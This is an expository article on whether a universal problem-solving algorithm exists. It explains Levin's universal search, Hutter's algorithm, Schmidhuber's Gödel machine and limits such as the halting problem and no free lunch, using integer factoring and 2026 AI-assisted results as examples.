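# Whether a Universal Problem-Solving Algorithm Exists, and How to Test for One

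## What would count as a universal problem-solving algorithm

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or a machine can follow without using judgement, such as the school method for long multiplication. Most algorithms do one job. A universal problem-solving algorithm would be a single fixed procedure that takes any problem from a very wide class and solves it, ideally almost as fast as the best method made for that problem alone. The idea comes from theoretical computer science, and some forms of it have been theorems since the 1970s. Other forms are open questions, and the same sentence, "a universal algorithm exists", can express any of them. At least four claims hide in it:

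1. The eventual claim: one procedure solves every solvable problem, given unlimited time.
2. The constant-factor claim: it does so while staying within a fixed multiple of the best specialist's running time, a specialist being an algorithm made for one problem.
3. The polynomial claim: it quickly solves every problem whose answers are quick to check, with "quickly" in a technical sense explained below.
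4. The practical claim: it is fast enough to use on the problems people actually have.

Each of the four needs its own evidence. The example for each is factoring, which means splitting a whole number into smaller numbers that multiply to give the original.

### Problems, instances and checkers

In the technical sense, a problem is a general task, such as factoring any whole number, and an instance is one case of it, such as factoring 9,797. The simplest specialized algorithm for factoring is trial division, which tries the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until one divides evenly. It succeeds on 9,797 at the twenty-fifth prime, 97, because 9,797 = 97 × 101. It never has to try primes above the number's square root, here about 99, because the product of two factors larger than the square root would be larger than the number itself.

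Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication. A fast procedure for testing whether a proposed answer is correct is called a checker. For large numbers, finding the factors takes far longer than checking them. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis published the two factors of a 270-digit challenge number in *RSA-896* (2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that finding them took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics chip running for 30 years. Any laptop can multiply the factors back together instantly. A reader can partly check the result by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does.

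Specialists have to face a whole problem and not a single instance. For 9,797 alone nothing beats a program that just prints "97".

In 1936, Alan Turing described a universal computer, a machine that takes the text of any program as input and runs it. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. A single procedure might therefore be able to do the work of all specialized procedures.

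### How running time grows

Computer scientists count steps instead of seconds, and they ask how the count grows with the size of the input. For factoring, the size $n$ is the number's length in binary digits, or bits, which is 14 for 9,797 and 896 for RSA-896. The square root of an $n$-bit number has about $n/2$ bits, so trial division may need up to about $2^{n/2}$ steps. This growth is exponential because $n$ is in the exponent. Growth is polynomial if the step count stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. At a billion steps a second, exponential and polynomial growth compare as follows.

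| Bits ($n$) | $n^3$ steps | Time | $2^{n/2}$ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 8 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 60 | 216,000 | 0.2 milliseconds | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | 1 second |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 13 days |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 8 milliseconds | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $4 \times 10^{13}$ years |
| 896 | $7.2 \times 10^{8}$ | 0.7 seconds | $7.3 \times 10^{134}$ | $2 \times 10^{118}$ years |

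In the top row, the exponential method is faster. The polynomial method overtakes it at about 30 bits, which is too small an input to matter here. In other cases the crossover can come at much larger inputs, and the growth rate alone does not determine where.

It also matters which instances the algorithm must solve. A worst-case guarantee covers every instance of a given size, while a typical-case guarantee covers most instances drawn at random in some stated way. In factoring, for example, trial division by the 25 primes below 100 finds a factor of about 88% of whole numbers. It fails on RSA-896, which was deliberately made by multiplying two large primes. Testing a factoring program on random numbers would therefore greatly overstate its ability to factor numbers like RSA-896.

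### Solving everything eventually

It is easy to prove that one algorithm can eventually solve every solvable problem that comes with a checker, meaning a program that tests whether an answer is correct. The algorithm lists every possible answer, shortest first, and runs the checker on each. If a correct answer exists, the algorithm reaches it. For example, it can find 97 as a prime factor of 9,797. The same code works for a sudoku or a timetable once someone supplies the right checker.

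If an instance has no answer, the listing runs forever unless its author builds in a stopping point. This is simple for factoring, since no factor exceeds the number itself. Where no checker exists, the procedure cannot recognise a correct answer and needs a substitute, such as a mathematical proof that a given program is right. Some problems have no algorithm at all, so the claim covers only solvable ones.

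A short logical argument is enough to establish this claim, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is fast enough to be useful. The smaller factor of RSA-896 has 448 bits, so blind listing would go through about $10^{134}$ candidates.

### Staying within a constant factor

The constant-factor claim adds a speed requirement. The slowdown factor, which is the universal algorithm's running time divided by the best specialist's on the same instance, must stay below some fixed number however large the instances grow. That number may differ from problem to problem.

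A small case makes a general problem-solving method plausible. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, considers two solvers when we don't know which is faster. Alternating between them until one produces an answer takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Leonid Levin's 1973 universal search extends this method to all programs, giving shorter ones more time.

The price therefore depends on the specialist's description length, the number of bits in its program when written in a fixed language. A related measure applies to any object at all. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that produces it,

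$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits and $U$ is the universal computer that runs it, also known as the reference machine. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a brief instruction generates it, while a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. As Hutter explains, changing the reference machine shifts $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$, and no algorithm computes $K$ exactly.

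An answer with a short description can still take a long time to compute. Given RSA-896, the phrase "the smallest prime factor of this number" describes its smaller factor, and a similarly short program will print it. If that program uses trial division, it runs for the $10^{118}$ years in the table.

How large can the constant be? Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives Levin's bound as

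$$2^{\ell(p^*)} \cdot t^*,$$

where $p^*$ is the fastest program for the problem and $t^*$ is its running time plus the time to verify its answer. Suppose the best factoring program were only 1,000 bits long, about as much as 125 typed characters. The multiplier is then $2^{1000}$, or roughly $10^{301}$, and it is the same for every number one might want to factor, so it really is a constant. Under that bound, a job that the specialist finishes in a millisecond could take the universal method more than $10^{290}$ years. Hutter himself calls universal search inapplicable in this form because of its "huge hidden multiplicative constants".

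A small multiplier is not enough either. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), Hutter reduced the multiplier to 5, relative to the fastest algorithm whose correctness and speed can be proved, but his method has an even larger fixed start-up time. He also cites Manuel Blum's theorem that some problems have no fastest algorithm, only an endless series of faster and longer ones. It is therefore more careful to compare the universal method with each specialized algorithm separately, and to let the constant depend on that algorithm.

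### Polynomial time for everything checkable

The polynomial claim uses an absolute standard instead of a comparison with specialists. It is usually stated for yes-or-no problems. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can verify a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given suitable evidence.

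Factoring can be rephrased as a yes-or-no question: does this number have a factor between 2 and $k$? A "yes" is easy to confirm, because the factor itself is the evidence. A series of these questions also recovers the factor. For 9,797, the candidates run from 2 to 98. The first question is whether a factor lies between 2 and 50 (no), and the second is whether one lies between 2 and 74 (no). Halving the remaining range each time, seven questions are enough to find 97. An $n$-bit number needs about $n/2$ questions.

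The polynomial claim amounts to saying that P and NP are the same class. This question is open, but most experts doubt that they are. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96%. Only a proof can settle the question, because however many instances an algorithm solves quickly, a larger one could still be hard.

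Factoring falls somewhere in between. In October 2026, *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) presented a computer-checked proof that an algorithm without random choices factors any $n$-bit number within $C_k \cdot 2^{n/k}$ steps, for every whole number $k$. The best earlier guarantee for such an algorithm was about $2^{n/5}$. The new bound grows more slowly than any fixed exponential, though the constant $C_k$ changes with $k$ and may be enormous. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reported that an AI system at Google proved a stronger bound a month later. The exponent in that bound grows roughly like the cube root of $n$, so the bound is still not polynomial. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors in polynomial time, but it needs a quantum computer, and *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) points out that nobody has built one that does useful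 work.

Even a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring on an ordinary computer would not prove that a universal problem-solving algorithm exists. Factoring is one problem in NP, and nobody has shown that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for the rest.

### Fast enough to use

The practical claim has no standard definition, so whoever makes it has to specify which problems the algorithm solves, at what sizes, on what machine, and within what time. Timed runs are the natural evidence.

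Events in factoring during 2026 show that practice and theory are only loosely connected. Weis factored RSA-896 by having Anthropic's model Claude adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips, with no new mathematical method. The proofs of October and November were new mathematics, but they did not lead to the factoring of any number that was previously out of reach. For the 2,048-bit numbers that protect much of today's internet traffic, the anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) extrapolates a difficulty about $3.5 \times 10^{10}$ times that of RSA-896, the same ratio given by the standard formula for the best known method. At 30 GPU-years for RSA-896, that is about a trillion GPU-years. Engineering continues to make progress at smaller sizes. AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, recently made attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper, but *Google DeepMind's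 AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure.

An algorithm with a polynomial bound could still be too slow to use. One that took $n^{20}$ steps would need about $10^{59}$ steps for RSA-896, a number that existing software factored in ten days. A more extreme example comes from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning "true" or "false" to many variables to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found 3-SAT algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than any fixed exponential, which most theorists had thought impossible. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's version is faster than brute force only above $10^{10000}$ variables. Computer scientists call such algorithms galactic,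 and Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, judges that most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms are galactic.

A galactic algorithm may be an early version of a useful one, since its constants can often be improved. Aaronson (2026) remarked in *Now It Can Be Told* that "constants can be and very often are improved!" He was writing about another impractical algorithm, a quantum attack on certain encryption schemes. But until someone makes the improvement, the proof does not support the claim that the algorithm is practical.

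### Judging a claim

The most common error in this field is to prove the eventual or the constant-factor claim and then announce the practical one. This is easy to do because "universal" and "optimal" accurately describe what the theorem establishes, and the summary omits the multiplier of $10^{301}$. A related confusion arose in November 2026, when a rumour spread that AI had cracked RSA, the encryption method that relies on factoring being hard. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) named six Google papers as a likely source of the rumour. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, replied that the papers only proved the known method's running time without relying on unproven assumptions, and made nothing faster. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of a polynomial-time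 factoring algorithm as of 25 November.

A judge should first identify the class of problems and ask whether each has a fast checker. The class can be narrower than it sounds. Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new 3-SAT algorithm yields nothing new for the travelling-salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The judge should then ask which of the four claims the evidence addresses, and whether it covers every instance or only typical ones. If the evidence is a theorem, the judge should use its actual constants to calculate the running time for an instance of a size that somebody needs solved. These checks take an afternoon with pencil and paper, and many claims will fail them.

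Timed trials come last because they use the most resources. For factoring, the judge would multiply secret primes to make new numbers of increasing size, run the candidate and the best existing factoring software on those numbers with the same hardware, and record both times. The checker would confirm that the factors are correct.

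## Algorithms proved to be within a constant of the best

Leonid Levin announced the constant-factor claim as a theorem in 1973 for problems that come with a fast checker, and Marcus Hutter extended it in 2002 to problems without one. Both results build on the alternation between two solvers, and factoring is a concrete example.

### Two solvers side by side

Trial division is slow to factor 9,797 because it has to reach the twenty-fifth prime, 97. Pierre de Fermat's method is faster. To factor $N$, it tries whole numbers $a$, starting just above the square root of $N$, until $a^2 - N$ is a square, $b^2$. Then $N = (a-b)(a+b)$. For 9,797 the first try succeeds, since $99^2 - 9{,}797 = 4 = 2^2$, and the factors are 97 and 101. But trial division is faster for 9,813. It finds the factor 3 on its second try, while Fermat's method has to try 1,538 values of $a$ to find $3 \times 3{,}271$.

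Someone who doesn't know which kind of number they will get can alternate between the two methods, one try at a time. This takes at most two tries for 9,797 and four for 9,813, at most double what the better method needs for each number. Both numbers together take at most six tries, compared with 27 for trial division alone and 1,539 for Fermat's method alone.

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives an example from planning software. A designer must choose between following each line of moves to its end (depth-first search) and examining all the short lines first (breadth-first search), and the wrong choice can make the search 10,000 or more times slower. Running both takes twice as long as running the better one alone, and programmers presumably did this long before 1973.

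There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all get equal shares of the time. The shares have to shrink and add up to no more than 1. Computational Complexity's *Universal Search* (2003) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the first program on a list gets half the time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The program in position $i$ runs $2^i$ times slower than it would alone. This factor is the same for every instance, so the constant-factor claim follows.

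The constant factor can be enormous, though. In a list of all bit strings, shortest first, a 10-bit program comes after 1,022 shorter strings, so its slowdown is at least $2^{1023}$, or about $10^{308}$. Levin's method reduces the slowdown for the same program to a few thousand at most.

### Universal search in phases

Levin's method sets each program's share by its length instead of its position. A program of $l$ bits gets the share $2^{-l}$. For the shares to add up to no more than 1, the programs need a code in which none is the beginning of another, as with telephone numbers. Each program can then claim all the binary fractions between 0 and 1 that start with its bits, which form an interval of width $2^{-l}$. Two such intervals never overlap, because a shared fraction would make one program the beginning of the other. The intervals therefore fit side by side into a stretch of length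 1:

$$\sum_p 2^{-l(p)} \le 1.$$

This is Kraft's inequality, and it carries most of the proof.

A computer that runs one program at a time can carry out the search in phases:

1. In phase $k$, run every program of length $l \le k$ from its start for $2^{k-l}$ steps, counting the time to check its output.
2. If an output passes the check, print it and stop.
3. Otherwise go on to phase $k+1$, which doubles every allowance and lets in programs one bit longer.

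By Kraft's inequality, phase $k$ takes at most $2^k$ steps. All phases up to and including phase $k$ together take at most

$$2 + 4 + \dots + 2^k = 2^{k+1} - 2.$$

Now take any program that solves the instance, with length $l$ and with $t$ steps for running and checking. It finishes in the first phase for which $2^{k-l} \ge t$, unless another program has already produced a correct answer. That phase is $l + \log_2 t$, rounded up. Rounding up less than doubles the allowance, so $2^k < 2 \cdot 2^l \cdot t$, and the whole search takes fewer than

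$$4 \cdot 2^{l} \cdot t$$

steps. The multiplier depends on the program but not on the instance. The argument works for every program, including the best specialist, and nobody has to know which program that is. (Chedid, following Ray Solomonoff, has 2 in place of 4, which is right when the program uses up its allowance exactly.)

A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps is allowed 1 step in phase 10, 512 in phase 19 and 1,024 in phase 20. The search therefore ends by phase 20, after at most $2^{21} - 2 = 2{,}097{,}150$ steps, about 2,100 times the program's own time. If the same program needs a million steps on a larger instance, the search ends by phase 30, after at most 2,147,483,646 steps, again about 2,100 times the program's own time.

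Useful programs are longer than 10 bits. The table shows the effect of the factor $2^l$ alone on a job that the specialist program finishes in a millisecond, counting each typed character as eight bits.

| Specialist's length | Typed characters | Factor $2^l$ | Time for a one-millisecond job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 5 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 35 years |
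| 80 bits | 10 | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | $4 \times 10^{13}$ years |
| 800 bits | 100 | $6.7 \times 10^{240}$ | $2 \times 10^{230}$ years |

A hundred-character program is short, perhaps three lines. More hardware would not make the search practical. Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, estimates that the visible universe contains fewer than $2^{306}$ atoms. If every atom were a computer and they shared the work equally, each would still have to do $2^{494}$ (about $5 \times 10^{148}$) times as much work as the specialist.

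Levin's 1973 note is two pages long and is reprinted in English in Trakhtenbrot (1984), *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*. It states in one sentence the theorem that for any search problem, some algorithm takes the best possible time, up to multiplication by a constant and the addition of a number comparable with the input's length. The note gives neither the algorithm nor a proof. Trakhtenbrot recalls that nobody in Novosibirsk knew Levin's algorithm, which is why Sazonov published his own in 1980. Computational Complexity's *The Levin Translation* (2024) provides a new English translation and a second version with proofs added, but the AI model Claude wrote those proofs as "educated guesses", so they shouldn't be attributed to Levin.

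The theorem implies that if any program factors numbers in polynomial time, then so does universal search, which anyone can write down today. Sheffield writes in a blog post on optimal algorithms that we know the asymptotically optimal algorithm for factoring without knowing how fast it runs. The program that makes it fast could be one that nobody has discovered, or one that works for reasons nobody can prove.

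### Why the search needs a checker

Most programs are useless for the task. Some never halt, and others print "Hello World", to use Hutter's example. One very short program prints "2" whatever its input, which is a correct factor for half of all whole numbers. Without a check, universal search would stop at the first such output, right or wrong. It can't remove all the bad programs beforehand, because no general procedure can determine which programs halt.

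The checker also has to be fast, since its time counts towards $t$. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* uses the multiplication of two square matrices (tables of numbers) as a counterexample. Hutter treated verifying a product as taking at least as long as computing it, and universal search verifies a great many wrong products before it finds the right one. A different difficulty arises when the task is to find the best solution. It is easy to confirm that a route visits every city, but harder to confirm that no shorter route exists.

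Trakhtenbrot points out that Levin's optimality theorem covers only inputs that have a solution, and he mentions an open question from Juris Hartmanis, whether any algorithm is optimal both for inputs that have a solution and for those that don't. If a school's timetable problem has no solution, universal search runs forever. Spending half the time checking every possible timetable ensures that the search eventually stops, but this may take exponential time, and Levin's theorem does not bound that time.

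### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter's 2002 algorithm replaces the checker with proofs. The user supplies a specification, which is an exact statement of the output that belongs to each input. It can be a formula or a slow program that already does the job. Three processes then share the computer:

1. The first gets 10% of the time. It lists all proofs in a fixed formal system and picks out those that establish two facts about some program $p$: that $p$ gives the specified output on every input, and that it takes at most $t_p(x)$ steps on input $x$. Each such program goes onto a list with its time bound.
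2. The second also gets 10%. It works out the listed bounds for the input at hand, with more time for pairs that have short descriptions, and records the lowest bound so far.
3. The third gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then from the start for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, changing to a better program whenever the second process has turned one up. The first output is the answer.

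No check is necessary at the end, because a proof already guarantees the output. Recognising a valid proof is mechanical work of the kind that proof-checking software such as Lean does every day. For every program $p$ with such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound itself, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on the input.

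The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Suppose the best program is already on the list, with bound $t$. The process finishes no later than the first round whose length $k$ exceeds $t$, and that $k$ is at most $2t$. All the rounds together, $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + k$, take fewer than $2k$ steps, and so fewer than $4t$. At 80% of the computer's time, $4t$ steps take $5t$. Giving the third process a larger share brings the factor down towards 4 but makes the constants larger, and Hutter wrote that he could not reduce it further. Some accounts, such as *The New AI*, give a factor of $1 + \epsilon$, meaning as close to 1 as one likes, but the 2002 proof does not establish this.

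Matrix multiplication illustrates the theorem. The school method takes about $2n^3$ operations for two $n \times n$ matrices. In 2002 Hutter could say that, on large enough matrices, his algorithm would match the best method in his example, which takes about $n^{2.81}$ operations, to within a factor of 5. It would also match any faster method with a proof, including any not yet discovered. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method built from additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can have a lower one. Hutter's 2002 algorithm achieves the new exponent without modification.

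The price is in the other two terms. Hutter's estimates are

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(p) + l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(\text{proof})+1} \cdot O\!\left(l(\text{proof})^2\right).$$

Suppose the formal proof is 10,000 bits long, or 1,250 characters, about half a page. Even if the factor hidden in the last term is only 1, $c_p$ is roughly $10^{3020}$ steps. If the first process keeps its list between runs, these steps are needed only once for many inputs to the same problem, but they still delay the first answer.

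Chedid proposes a simpler variant and concludes that it has no huge additive term. His analysis assumes that the search stops within the winning program's own time bound. But the variant doesn't start writing a proof of $l$ bits until its time budget reaches $2^l$, so the assumption fails on every input that the program would solve faster than that. The variant therefore still has a start-up time that his formula omits.

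Hutter's algorithm also leaves out some programs that Levin's would find, namely those that always work but cannot be proved correct in the chosen formal system. It does include programs with a proof of correctness but no good time bound, because a program's actual running time can serve as its bound. The guaranteed factor is then $5 + d_p$ instead of 5, which is as bad as Levin's. *Universal Search* (Computational Complexity) noted that a good factoring method might well lack a proved running time. The best known factoring method had no proved running time until 2026. Hutter restricts the comparison to programs with proofs to avoid Blum's theorem that some problems have no fastest algorithm.

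Hutter's own algorithm is one of the excluded programs. It relies on whatever its formal system proves, so it is correct only if that system is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. A proof of the algorithm's correctness inside the system would therefore also prove the system's consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Hutter credits the observation to Peter van Emde Boas. The argument for the algorithm's correctness is sound, but it has to be made outside the formal system.

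### The Gödel machine

In Levin's and Hutter's methods, the outer procedure that allocates time never changes, so its waste is never reduced. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, puts the resulting slowdowns at typically far more than $10^{1000}$. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had proposed to remedy this with a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its search procedure, as soon as it has a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

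The machine starts with an ordinary solver for the task and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has until time $T$ to find a short round trip through many cities. Its only reward, given at time $T$, is 1 divided by the length of the best trip found so far. Searching for proofs leaves less time to search for routes, so the utility function automatically accounts for the time spent on proofs.

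The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs, and it waits for a theorem of one particular form:

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching}).$$

When such a theorem turns up, the machine runs the rewrite.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that the machine will not make a small improvement if waiting for a larger one would be worth more. The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of every rewrite that the present code might still find. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false, and a consistent system could not prove it. By the same reasoning, the machine can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is better by the standard of the old one.

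This result is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. The theorem covers only the rewrites the machine makes, so a machine that never finds a proof also satisfies it. How soon the machine finds its first proof depends on its initial searcher, for which Schmidhuber uses a form of Levin's universal search. It runs through programs that write proofs, since a short program can produce a long, repetitive proof. The searcher takes at most a constant factor longer than the best such program, but the constant is again enormous for any program of ordinary length. The machine could remove this slowdown by rewriting its searcher, but it must first find a useful proof with the slow initial one.

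Schmidhuber grants that the difficulty of proving a change to be an improvement varies with the task. In one of his examples, the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly, the initial solver is stuck in a long set-up phase, and a short proof shows that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing. In other cases no proof exists, and he answers that people could not do much about those either. This is unconvincing, because people often adopt improvements without proof. They used the best factoring method for decades because it did well in tests, while its running time still rested on unproven assumptions. A Gödel machine could accept such evidence only if its axioms already stated how much weight to give it.

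### What the notation hides

Computer scientists usually write these results in a notation that drops constants. In Levin's course notes, $f(n) = O(g(n))$ means that the ratio $f(n)/g(n)$ stays below some finite number for all $n$. The number can be arbitrarily large, so if the specialist takes time $t$, methods that take $2t$ and $2^{800}t$ both run in time $O(t)$. Hutter warned in 2002 that the notation can be "severely misleading", and gave $10^{42} = O(1)$ as an example.

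For most algorithms, leaving the constant out of the notation does little harm. In Sheffield's example, an algorithm that takes $5{,}000{,}000n$ steps becomes faster than one that takes $5n^2$ once $n$ passes a million, and inputs of that size occur in practice. With universal search, however, the constant accounts for practically all of the running time.

Hutter discusses two versions of universal search, one that divides its time among programs by their position on a list and one that divides it by their length. For a 10-bit program, the first had a slowdown of about $10^{308}$ and the second about 2,100. Hutter observes that the first is still asymptotically as good as the second, because the length-based search is itself a program on the list, and the position-based search runs it at a fixed fraction of full speed. The argument is correct, but it shows that two methods can be equivalent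 in this sense even when one is clearly preferable in practice.

A smaller exponent can also make little practical difference. In October 2026 an Anthropic model found a new algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers on a list that add up to zero. Its running time grows as $n^{1.9992}$, compared with $n^2$ for the old method. This refuted a conjecture that many other results depended on. But even if both methods had the same constant, the new one would be twice as fast only when $n^{0.0008} = 2$, at a list length of $2^{1250}$, or about $10^{376}$.

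RSA-896 illustrates the effect of the hidden constant on an actual instance. Suppose that an excellent factoring program takes 800 bits. Universal search first runs this program in phase 800. But the smaller factor of RSA-896 has 448 bits, so a program that just prints that factor is only a little longer than 448 bits, and the search reaches it hundreds of phases sooner. On this number, universal search is therefore blind guessing with added overhead. The excellent program could help only with numbers longer than about 1,600 bits, whose smaller factor is longer than the program, and for those the search takes more than $10^{240}$ steps.

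A better programming language can reduce the slowdown for some problems, but not for all of them. The slowdown depends on the reference machine, so a designer could give the best factoring method a 10-bit name, and universal search would then factor numbers a few thousand times slower than that method. But at most 1,024 specialists can have 10-bit names, and Kraft's inequality means that each short name leaves less room for all the others. A designer can still favour the specialists they expect to need. Most attempts to shrink the constant start from this idea, including those that learn from earlier problems which specialists to favour.

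### What the theorems establish

Levin proved the constant-factor claim for problems with a fast checker, on instances that have an answer. Hutter proved it for problems with an exact specification, compared with specialized algorithms whose correctness and speed can be proved, plus a start-up time. Both classes of problems are very wide. The Gödel machine's theorem differs because it compares a rewrite with the machine's own alternatives, not with specialized algorithms.

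None of the three results gives a running time for any problem. If factoring is hard, universal search is slow at factoring, even though it is still optimal up to a constant. The results also don't support the practical claim, because the slowdown is a factor of about $10^{240}$ for a program of a hundred characters.

These algorithms are useful in mathematics even if nobody runs them. Researchers sometimes wonder whether a problem might have an endless series of algorithms with running times such as $n^{2.1}$, $n^{2.01}$ and $n^{2.001}$, but no single algorithm that matches them all. Sheffield points out that Hutter's algorithm rules this out for algorithms with proofs and easily computed time bounds, since it matches every member of the series up to constants.

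Andrey Kolmogorov, in whose seminar Levin presented his work, was the first person to judge the idea. Levin (2022) recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that Kolmogorov was not impressed and found optimality "too abstract for the issue at hand". Kolmogorov was interested instead in Levin's other discovery, that every search problem can be reduced to a single problem about tilings, and advised him to publish that. Levin delayed publishing for years, until trouble with the Soviet authorities made him fear he would lose the chance. In 1972 he hurriedly submitted several papers, and Kolmogorov agreed that one could include the optimal search.

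Levin disputes that the constants have to be enormous. His proof guarantees the bound of $2^l$ for one particular method, but it does not rule out a cleverer universal method with a much smaller factor. In his version of the search, each unnecessary bit that the reference machine requires in a program doubles the time, so the constant depends on how many such bits the machine requires. He suspects that human brains require very few.

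Levin also asks about a specific problem, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, which can stand in for all search problems. He asks whether, for every algorithm that solves it, some other algorithm is at least ten times faster on infinitely many networks, or whether there is a "perfect" algorithm that no other can beat by that much, even on a specially chosen infinite set. The figure of 10 is arbitrary, and the definition of time must exclude tricks such as enlarging the alphabet so that each step does more work. Levin listed the question as open in 2022. A perfect algorithm would be within a constant factor of the best, with a constant small enough to be useful.

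## Proven limits and what they leave open

Levin's question about a perfect algorithm is open, but several theorems rule out certain kinds of universal algorithm, though people sometimes cite them as if they ruled out every kind. The proofs are short, and working through them shows which kinds each theorem rules out.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Every instance has a definite answer, yet Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers them all correctly.

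To see why, number all programs and write $\varphi_i(x)$ for the output of program $i$ on input $x$. Suppose a halting decider existed. We could then write a program that takes a number $i$ and uses the decider to check whether program $i$ stops on input $i$. If it does, the new program computes $\varphi_i(i)$ and prints that number plus 1. Otherwise it prints 0. The new program always stops, and it has a number too, say $k$. On input $k$ its output is $\varphi_k(k)$ by definition and $\varphi_k(k) + 1$ by construction, which is impossible, so no halting decider exists.

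*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses the same step, called diagonalization, to show that no procedure that always stops can reproduce the output of every program that always stops. Adding 1 to such a procedure's answer for program $i$ on input $i$ gives another program that always stops but whose output the procedure does not reproduce. A fully universal procedure must therefore run forever on some inputs, as universal search does on a timetable problem with no solution.

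These results rule out an algorithm that answers every well-posed question. They don't affect the eventual claim, which covers only solvable problems. They also don't give specialists an advantage, because no specialist can solve the halting problem either. Parts of the halting problem are still manageable: running a program confirms that it stops, if it does, and a table can list the answers for any finite set of programs.

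### No free lunch

The no free lunch theorem concerns search by trial. A hidden function $f$ assigns a value to each point of a finite set $X$, and the values come from a finite set $Y$. A search method asks for the value at one point at a time. It may use the earlier answers to choose the next point, but it never asks about the same point twice. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for any two such methods $a$ and $b$, and any sequence of $m$ values,

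$$\sum_f P(v_1,\dots,v_m \mid f, m, a) = \sum_f P(v_1,\dots,v_m \mid f, m, b).$$

Across all functions, every sequence of values occurs equally often with both methods, so any score calculated from those values has the same average for both.

The proof is by counting. The value at the first point splits the functions into $|Y|$ groups of equal size, one for each possible value. Within each group, the method's next point is fixed, and the value there splits the group equally again. After $m$ queries, each sequence of values belongs to exactly $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions, whichever points the method queries.

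There are eight functions from three points to the values 0 and 1. The table shows how many queries it takes to find a 1 when searching from right to left and from left to right.

| Values (left, middle, right) | Right end first | Left end first | Non-decreasing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | none to find | none to find | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | no |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
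| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Each order needs 11 queries in total, as does a method that picks its second point after seeing the first value. But if the values never decrease from left to right, only four functions are possible, and the order matters. Querying the right end first finds a 1 immediately in three of the four cases and takes 3 queries in total. Querying the left end first does so in only one case and takes 6. On the other four functions, the totals are 8 for starting at the right and 5 for starting at the left, so starting at the right saves three queries on the first group but needs three more on the second.

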